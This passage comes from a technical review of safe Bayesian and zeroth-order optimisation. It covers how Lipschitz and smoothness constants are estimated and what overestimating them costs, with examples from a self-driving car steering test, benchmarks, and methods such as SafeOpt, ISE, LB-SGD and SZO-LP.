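Estimates of L from few readings can also be too large. *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026) searches among strings of zeros and ones, and estimates L from statistical models of the safety functions during the search. Early in the search, the models had too little training data, and the paper attributes the method's slow progress at that stage to overestimates of L. It uses a correction to limit them.

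### What worked in practice

Bunin and François admit that no method can rigorously guarantee a correct constant for a general experimental function, and that the estimates are hard to test because the true constants are unknown. They instead judge an estimate by its results. A broken constraint is strong evidence that a constant was too small, and very slow progress may mean that it was too large.

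Most of Bunin and François's evidence comes from the SCFO solver, a program by Bunin that relies heavily on Lipschitz constants. They find François and Bonvin's 2014 optimisation of a laboratory fuel-cell stack the most telling experiment. It used no theoretical model, so the solver fitted its first constants to data and then refined them with the consistency check. The system satisfied both constraints and came close to its best efficiency without too many iterations. Bunin and François describe these results as limited.

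The solver also tuned controllers for a water tank and a mechanical torsion system, starting from one more experiment than there were variables. These tests had no experimental constraints, so they give no evidence about safety.

In simulations of six test problems with experimental constraints, some of the estimated Lipschitz constants were too small and led to violations. These were few and very small on some problems, but larger and more frequent on others. Consistently large violations were rare, which Bunin and François take as a sign that the check eventually corrects poor first estimates. This is reasonable, but the solver learned from violations that had already happened.

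In 2016, Bunin got better results with a more cautious method, a modified version of a classic procedure that runs small experiments on either side of the current setting in every variable. After each round, the algorithm fitted a linear model to the results, used its slopes as local Lipschitz constants and enlarged them to allow for noise and curvature. It broke no constraint on three test problems, though that is a small sample. Local constants are easier to estimate than one constant for the whole range because they need to hold only over short steps.

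### The dispute over estimating L

Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating L from new trials when no unsafe trial is acceptable. They argue that estimating L requires measuring f at safe settings, but the experimenter needs L to know which settings are safe. A preliminary tuning phase does not solve this problem, because the safety requirement applies from the first trial.

This argument does not affect constants that come from physical laws, a simulator or records of similar machines, since none of these requires a new trial on this machine. An experimenter with a large safe seed can also measure slopes inside it, but those measurements only give a lower limit on L. Without another assumption, they can justify raising the constant but not lowering it.

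One such assumption is a limit on curvature. If the slope at the measured setting is 0.5 and can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, it is at most 1.5 anywhere within one unit of that setting, so the experimenter can use 1.5 as a local constant there. This replaces the unknown L with an unknown limit on curvature, which helps only if the curvature limit is easier to justify.

Fiedler and colleagues nonetheless base LoSBO on a Lipschitz constant, because they think engineers can judge this constant more easily than an RKHS norm. Tokmak and colleagues object that LoSBO's noise bound and Lipschitz constant are also unknown, and that estimating the constant is "similarly nontrivial" to estimating the norm.

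Murali and colleagues write in 2026 that a Lipschitz constant can be more intuitive to estimate from data, although their own algorithm assumes a known one. Dominik Baumann co-wrote both this paper and the one by Tokmak and colleagues. The 2026 review by Stenger and colleagues calls finding an upper bound not trivial, and two of its authors, Johanna Menn and Sebastian Trimpe, also co-wrote the LoSBO paper. Chemical engineers had reached a similar view by 2013, when *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility and Optimality of Real-Time Optimization Schemes* listed suitable constants among the requirements that may be unrealistic in practice.

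These statements conflict less than they appear to. An engineer can understand a limit on slope without knowing whether it is correct. If all the information has to come from readings, Tokmak and colleagues are right that the two numbers are in a similar position, because readings give only a lower limit on either. The Lipschitz constant has the advantage when somebody knows the machine well enough to set an upper limit on its slopes before the first trial. Whether anyone does has to be checked for each machine.

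### Choosing the constants for a car's steering

The study by Menn and colleagues shows how researchers at RWTH Aachen University and engineers at ZF, a car-parts supplier, chose the constants when tuning the steering controller of a self-driving Opel Astra. They describe the work as the first real-world use of a LoSBO-type algorithm.

The car drove laps of a closed track with two straights and two bends, at about 55 km/h on the straights. The controller had three adjustable parameters. The objective combined the car's average errors in position and direction with its largest distance from the planned path. The two safety constraints described earlier required the car to stay within 2 metres of the path and limited its yaw rate (turning speed) to 0.2 radians per second after a disturbance. The yaw-rate limit was necessary because some controllers followed the bends closely but made the car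 oscillate on the straights.

Because stopping after every lap would have been impractical, the algorithm chose the next parameters during the current lap and used only completed laps to certify settings.

Because each parameter ran from 0 to 1, the constants below are per full range.

| Experiment | Parameters tuned | L for distance from path (m) | L for yaw rate (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 10 | 3 |
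| First test on the car | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Second test on the car | 3 | 10 | 1.5 |

For the simulations, Menn and colleagues estimated the constants from a grid of points and their knowledge of the system. For the car, they relied on expert knowledge and what they had learned from the simulations. This avoids the circularity that Fiedler and colleagues describe, because choosing the constants required no unsafe trial on the car, but it does not prove that the constants were large enough.

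If the car experiments used the same noise bounds as the simulations, the yaw-rate constant was the main limit on how far each step could go. A car that did not turn at all would have a yaw-rate margin of 0.2, which the simulations' noise bound of 0.1 would reduce to 0.1. With L = 1.5, the certificate would then reach at most 0.067 of a parameter's range. The path constraint, with a margin of at most 1.9 metres after noise, would allow up to 0.475 of the range in the first test and 0.19 in the second.

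The constant of 1.5 was also only half the value from the simulations, and it stayed the same when the number of parameters rose from one to three. More parameters give the yaw rate more ways to change, so the required constant can grow. The paper does not explain the choice. If 3 had been the right value for the car, a step certified with a margin of 0.1 could have led to a yaw rate of 0.3 instead of 0.2. 1.5 may have been adequate, but the published information is not enough to tell.

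In simulation, the researchers ran each method 100 times for each number of parameters. Neither their algorithm nor a SafeOpt variant that used heuristic confidence bounds ever broke a constraint, so the simulations do not show that one was safer than the other. The versions that chose parameters during a lap found better controllers than the SafeOpt variant when tuning two or three parameters.

Neither test on the car broke a constraint. The first improved the objective by 70%. Its search explored nearly the whole safe set and found its best controller close to the boundary, which makes the absence of violations more impressive than if it had stayed near the seed. The second test started from a safe set chosen with the help of the first and improved the objective by a further 28%.

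The 28 safe laps in the two tests are good evidence that the method is practical but weaker evidence that the constants were valid. If each lap had an independent 10% chance of breaking a constraint, all 28 would still be safe about one time in twenty.

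## What a constant that is too large costs

A very large L keeps the certificates valid but slows the search. Suppose a safe setting has margin m, and the safety value really falls by s per unit of distance on the way to the boundary. The longest certified step is m/L, and over that step the safety value falls by s · m/L. The margin that remains is

m · (1 − s/L).

Each further step towards the boundary leaves the same fraction of the remaining margin, so after k steps the margin is m · (1 − s/L)^k. The table shows how many steps the search takes to use up 99% of its initial margin.

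| L compared with the true slope s | Fraction left after each step | Steps to use up 99% |
|---|---|---|
| equal | 0 | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.5 | 7 |
| 5 times | 0.8 | 21 |
| 10 times | 0.9 | 44 |
| 100 times | 0.99 | 459 |

For large overestimates, the number of steps is about 4.6 · L/s, so doubling L doubles the number of trials. Bunin and François advise against choosing a "very big" constant for this reason. *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility and Optimality of Real-Time Optimization Schemes* warns that plant operators may never adopt a method that promises the optimum only after 10,000 experiments.

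### Noise, grids and more variables

LoSBO subtracts the noise bound E from every reading. If the errors happen to be zero, m − E shrinks by the factor 1 − s/L, so the search levels off where the true margin equals E. With E = 0.5 and s = 2, it stops a quarter of a unit short of the boundary. With a larger L, the search takes longer to reach the same point.

On a grid, a larger L makes the search stop farther from the boundary. The search can certify the next setting only if the certified radius is at least the grid spacing w, which requires a margin of at least E + L · w. In a noise-free search with a starting margin of 1, a true slope of 1 and a spacing of 0.01, setting L = 1 certifies everything up to the boundary in one step. With L = 10, the search stops after 27 steps with a margin of 0.09. With L = 100, it stops after one grid step, with 99% of its margin unused. If the seed's margin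 had been slightly smaller, the search with L = 100 would never have started, like the SafeOpt runs with a large norm bound.

A finer grid helps, but the number of settings grows quickly with the number of variables. With 500 values per variable, two variables give 250,000 settings and three give 125 million.

The number of variables also affects how many trials it takes to certify a whole region. Covering a ball of radius R with balls of radius r takes at least (R/r)ⁿ of them in n dimensions, because their total volume must be at least that of the large ball. If R is five times r, that is 25 balls with two variables, 3,125 with five and nearly 10 million with ten. Doubling L halves r, which multiplies these minimums by 4, 32 and 1,024.

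The exponential growth with the number of variables applies to a search that has to map the safe region because the location of the best setting is unknown. A search that only has to follow a straight path to a better setting avoids most of it, since the number of steps along a path grows in proportion to L whatever the number of variables.

### A benchmark with the exact steepest slope

In their 2022 benchmark, Kim and colleagues set the Lipschitz constant L to the steepest gradient in the range, which was far too large for the areas the algorithms searched. They ran each algorithm 20 times, with 100 trials per run, on two functions of two variables over a 500 by 500 grid of settings.

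The Sphere function, −(x₁² + x₂²), is a single rounded hill, and the threshold made 95% of the settings unsafe. SafeOpt did well there. On the other function, the four-peaked Styblinski–Tang described earlier, SafeOpt barely improved on its safe seeds.

The slope of this function in one variable reaches 172.5 at the edge of the range, but never exceeds 19.9 between the peaks at about −2.90 and 2.75. The constant was therefore nearly nine times larger than it needed to be for a move from one peak to the next.

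At the lower of the benchmark's two thresholds, a safe path leads from one of the two middle-sized peaks, where f is 64.2, to the highest peak, 5.65 units away. A search that started there and headed straight along this path would need at least 40 trials or so with L = 172.5, but only about five with L = 20. SafeOpt isn't given the direction, and it had only 100 trials.

Kim and colleagues offer the large constant as a possible explanation, but they report no run with a smaller one. The constant was also too large on the Sphere, where the safe settings form a disc of radius 1.26. The slope within that disc is at most 2.5, while L was at least 10. On both functions, a trial at the top of a peak certified only about a tenth of the distance to the edge of its safe region. The large constant is therefore a good explanation for why SafeOpt did not travel between peaks, but it may not fully explain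 why SafeOpt did not climb the peak it started on.

The benchmark also included Safe-UCB, which always tries the certified setting with the highest upper confidence bound, and versions of both algorithms that certify from the confidence bounds alone. On the Sphere, the versions without L found better settings than the originals but made more unsafe trials. On Styblinski–Tang, the results depended on the algorithm:

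- SafeOpt without L settled quickly on a local peak and made no unsafe trials.
- Safe-UCB without L, started from ten seeds on two peaks, found the highest peak at the lower threshold but made many unsafe trials on the way.
- An evolutionary algorithm with the nearest-neighbour filter of Kaji and co-workers found the highest peak even at the higher threshold, which cuts all four peaks off from one another. It could jump the gaps because the filter does not guarantee safety, and it also made unsafe trials.

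Ending each run at its first unsafe trial changed the ranking. On Styblinski–Tang, the evolutionary algorithm did very poorly because its first failure usually came early, and the two versions without L did best. On the Sphere, only the two algorithms with L still converged efficiently. A large constant is therefore a poor choice when several failures are acceptable, but it may be worth using when none are.

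### Stopping at a constraint before reaching the optimum

A search can also stop far from the optimum even with a good constant. Suppose the safety value is the height y above a straight wall, the threshold is 0, and x runs from 0 to 10. The objective is x − y, so the best setting is the far end of the wall, where x = 10 and y = 0. The search starts at x = 0 and y = 1 and always moves in the direction that improves the objective fastest, diagonally towards the wall.

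On this diagonal, x increases by exactly as much as y decreases. Since y can decrease by at most 1 before the search reaches the wall, x never exceeds 1. As the height shrinks, the certified radius shrinks in every direction, including along the wall and away from it. The search approaches x = 1, y = 0 but never gets past it, however many trials it makes and whatever L is.

Bunin and François call this premature convergence. It can happen even when another method always supplies the true optimum as the target, if the straight line to that optimum passes through unsafe settings. In 2011, Bunin and his co-authors argued that most of the improvement comes before the search reaches a constraint, and gave a numerical example. Two years later, in *Sufficient Conditions*, three of them accepted that this might not always be true and proposed a remedy.

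The remedy uses the gradient of each safety function at the current setting:

1. Choose a small margin ε. While every safety function has a margin above ε, move towards the target as usual.
2. If a safety function's margin is ε or less, allow only targets in directions that would raise its value at a minimum rate.
3. Replace the original target by the nearest target that meets this condition, and take the certified step towards it.

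In the example, the search then levels off at a height of about ε and slides along the wall. Bunin and his co-authors prove that the certified fraction of each step now stays above a fixed positive number, so the search can't stall in this way. Requiring every step to improve the objective as well leads the search to a **KKT point** (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point), a setting that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum.

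The proof assumes exact measurements, known gradients and Lipschitz constants strictly larger than the true steepest slopes. The safety functions must also be twice continuously differentiable, with gradients that don't vanish near the boundary. Their curvature must be bounded, but the bound can be unknown. Step 3 can fail if two constraints conflict, so that every direction that raises one safety value lowers the other.

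Sliding along a wall still takes many steps when L is large. With ε = 0.1 and L = 2, each step is about 0.05 long, so the remaining 9 units take roughly 180 steps. With L = 10, they take about 900. A larger ε makes the steps longer but leaves the search farther from an optimum on the boundary, so a user might start with a large ε and reduce it later.

### Constants for part of the range

The simplest way to reduce these effects is to use local constants, proposed by Bunin and François, which limit the slope only within a smaller box. In the benchmark, the square from −3 to 3 contains all four peaks, and its single Euclidean constant is 28.2, compared with 244 for the full range. A search that uses the local constant must keep each step inside the square, so its certified radius is the smaller of the margin divided by 28.2 and the distance to the square's edge.

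An engineer who uses a local constant has to know where the steep part begins. In the benchmark this is easy because the formula is known. On a real machine, the engineer needs a physical reason to believe that the slopes are small inside the chosen box.

In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) apply the idea to the RKHS norm. They argue that a function may behave badly mainly in unsafe regions, for example where a controller becomes unstable, and that a search that never enters those regions shouldn't have to allow for this behaviour. Their algorithm estimates a separate norm for the convex hull of the settings tried so far (the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them), for a somewhat larger region around it and for the whole range. It runs SafeOpt's steps with each estimate and tries the most uncertain of the three candidates.

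To produce the estimates, a neural network trained on artificial functions with known norms first predicts the norm from the readings. The algorithm then generates random functions that fit the readings, and raises the prediction if it is below their average norm plus a statistical allowance. Tokmak and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is large enough with a chosen probability if the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the true norm. They report better results than SafeOpt's in numerical experiments, and also ran the algorithm on a real Furuta pendulum.

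### Exploring without a Lipschitz constant

Berkenkamp and colleagues' variant of SafeOpt does not use L to certify settings or to find expanders. Researchers still use its rule for expanders, for example in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026). According to *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, avoiding L in this way gives up the guarantee on exploration.

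*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) replaces the search for expanders with an algorithm, ISE, that estimates how much a trial at a certified setting x would reduce the uncertainty about whether another setting z is safe. This uncertainty is greatest when the model gives z an even chance of being safe, and almost zero when that chance is near 0 or 1. ISE compares all pairs of a certified x and any z in the range, and tries the x from the pair with the largest expected reduction. It can therefore skip a very uncertain setting if a trial there would reveal nothing about which settings are safe.

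ISE's guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's. If the safe set stops growing, the model's uncertainty inside it falls below any chosen level after a finite number of trials, so ISE cannot neglect part of the safe set forever. The guarantee does not establish which settings ISE will eventually certify, because that depends on how the Gaussian process generalises from the particular readings.

Bottero and colleagues compared ISE with StageOpt, which separates exploration from optimisation. They changed StageOpt to certify settings from the confidence bounds and use L only to find expanders, so a badly chosen L could affect only exploration. On 100 random functions of two variables, ISE expanded the safe set at least as fast as StageOpt did with any constant they tried. ISE did about as well as the expander rule of Berkenkamp and colleagues, so the experiment supports dropping L from exploration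 more than it supports ISE's new criterion.

They also tested f(x) = e^(−x) + 0.05, which falls towards 0.05 as x grows and so always stays above the threshold of 0. With L too large, StageOpt found no more expanders as soon as its estimates got close to the threshold. With L too small, it treated almost every setting as an expander and wasted trials where f is far above the threshold. Here an L that was too small only slowed the search, because the certificates did not depend on L.

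ISE doesn't need a grid. Bottero and colleagues consider SafeOpt-like methods difficult to apply with more than three variables, but ISE still expanded the safe set with five. For nine and ten variables, they restricted each search to a random line and made the measurements noisier in one half of the range. Across 70 runs, ISE came closer to the best safe setting than the StageOpt-like methods, because it takes the noise into account when choosing a trial. To choose each trial, ISE must optimise over x and z together, which doubles the number of variables in the calculation.

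A method that drops L can still be overly cautious, because a large β also shrinks the safe set. Bottero and colleagues used the common choice β = 2 in their experiments, without the guarantee for the whole run.

### Limiting how fast the gradient changes

Another group of methods replaces the slope limit in the certificate by a limit on how fast the slope itself can change. A function is **M-smooth** if its gradient changes by at most M times the distance between two settings. If the gradient at x is g, then

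f(x') ≥ f(x) + g · (x' − x) − (M/2) · ‖x' − x‖².

The second term uses the actual slope in the direction of the step, and the third allows for the slope getting worse along the step. A Lipschitz certificate assumes the steepest possible slope from the start.

The gradient is zero at a peak, so if the function is M-smooth, a margin of m there certifies a radius of √(2m/M). The Styblinski–Tang function has M = 134 over the full range. At a peak with a margin of 25, this gives a radius of 0.61, whereas the Lipschitz constant L = 172.5 gives 0.145. The radius from smoothness is about four times as large, even though the curvature and the slope are both greatest at the edge of the range.

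The advantage grows near the boundary, because the square root of a small margin is much larger than the margin. In the wall example, if M = 1 and the search moves along at a height of 0.1, each step can be √0.2 ≈ 0.45 long instead of 0.05. The remaining 9 units then take about 20 steps instead of 180. If the search needs two extra trials at each stop to estimate the gradient, the total is about 60 trials. With more variables, estimating the gradient takes more trials, so the saving shrinks.

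Usmanova, As and colleagues (2024), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build an algorithm called LB-SGD on this idea. It adds a penalty to the quantity being minimised, −η · log(margin) for each safety function, where η is a small weight. The penalty grows without limit as a margin approaches zero, so following the downhill direction also steers the search away from the boundary. To limit the step, let a be the current margin and θ the size of the slope in the chosen direction. LB-SGD moves by at most

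a / (2θ + √(a · M)),

which guarantees that at least half of the margin remains. With several safety functions, the smallest such step applies. When the measurements are noisy, the algorithm uses a lower confidence bound for a and an upper one for θ.

An earlier version of the method used L, but Usmanova and colleagues changed the method because L is usually unknown or overestimated. For f(x) = ‖x‖², for example, the steepest slope depends on how wide a range of x is considered, while the smoothness constant M is 2 everywhere. They acknowledge that smoothness constants can be overestimated too. Readings can show that a value of L or M is too small, but not that it is large enough, and the theory assumes that the user knows M.

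Under the paper's assumptions, all trials are safe with a chosen probability. The algorithm comes within an error ε of a KKT point after a number of measurements proportional to d²/ε⁷, where d is the number of variables. If the objective and constraints are convex, the power of ε falls to 6, apart from logarithmic factors, and the algorithm comes within ε of the best value overall. In the general case, halving ε multiplies the bound by 128, whereas doubling d only quadruples it. The power of ε is high because the method is very sensitive to measurement noise. Close to the boundary the margin is small, so a small error in it badly distorts the penalty, and the algorithm has to average many measurements.

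In a test with four variables, a quadratic objective and linear constraints, LB-SGD needed fewer trials than a SafeOpt variant and LineBO, a method that searches along one line at a time. LB-SGD ran in 0.8 seconds, the SafeOpt variant in 213 and LineBO in 41. On another problem with 20 variables, LB-SGD took 2.7 seconds and LineBO took 1,038. LineBO did badly when the optimum was on the boundary of the safe region, because few lines through a setting near the boundary lead to better settings that are also safe. When the researchers moved the optimum inside the region, LineBO worked well. LB-SGD finds only a local optimum, whereas SafeOpt looks for the best setting in the whole reachable safe set.

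Usmanova and colleagues also used LB-SGD to train simulated robots with about 588,400 adjustable parameters, too many for any grid search. The robots moved from an easier navigation task to a harder one without exceeding the safety limit, but performed slightly worse than robots trained with a method that did exceed it. The gradients came from a learned model of the environment, so the theorem's assumptions did not strictly hold.

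Safe zeroth-order methods, which measure function values but not gradients, avoid the penalty. The SZO-QQ algorithm in *Safe Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization Using Quadratic Local Approximations* (2022) estimates gradients from small test steps and uses them with the smoothness constants to construct a region of certified settings around the current one. It moves to the best setting in that region, counting distance from the current setting slightly against each candidate, and repeats this until the steps are shorter than a chosen length.

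In *Safe Zeroth-Order Optimization Using Linear Programs*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that this approach slows down near the boundary, where the certified regions become small. Their algorithm, SZO-LP, picks a direction that improves the objective and moves away from every nearly active constraint, much like the remedy for premature convergence. It then takes a step in that direction within the certified region. They prove that every trial is safe and that, under mild conditions, some of the settings it visits come arbitrarily close to a KKT point.

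On a simulated electricity network with 11 variables and 158 constraints, SZO-LP, SZO-QQ, LB-SGD and a fourth method all kept within the constraints and ended with a generating cost close to 800.14, the value obtained by optimising with the true model. When the smallest margin first fell below 0.005, SZO-QQ had reached a cost of 805.27 and SZO-LP 801.77. SZO-LP also solved its first 60 subproblems in 5.6 seconds, compared with 72 for SZO-QQ, because it considers only the nearly active constraints. LB-SGD needed more trials than SZO-LP or SZO-QQ.

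SZO-LP still needs L. The test steps for estimating a gradient have to be safe before the gradient is known, so Guo and colleagues limit the step length to the smallest margin divided by L. Overestimating L makes these steps very short. That does little harm in their noise-free simulation, but on a real machine the change in f over a very short step may be smaller than the measurement error. Guo and colleagues leave noisy measurements to future work.
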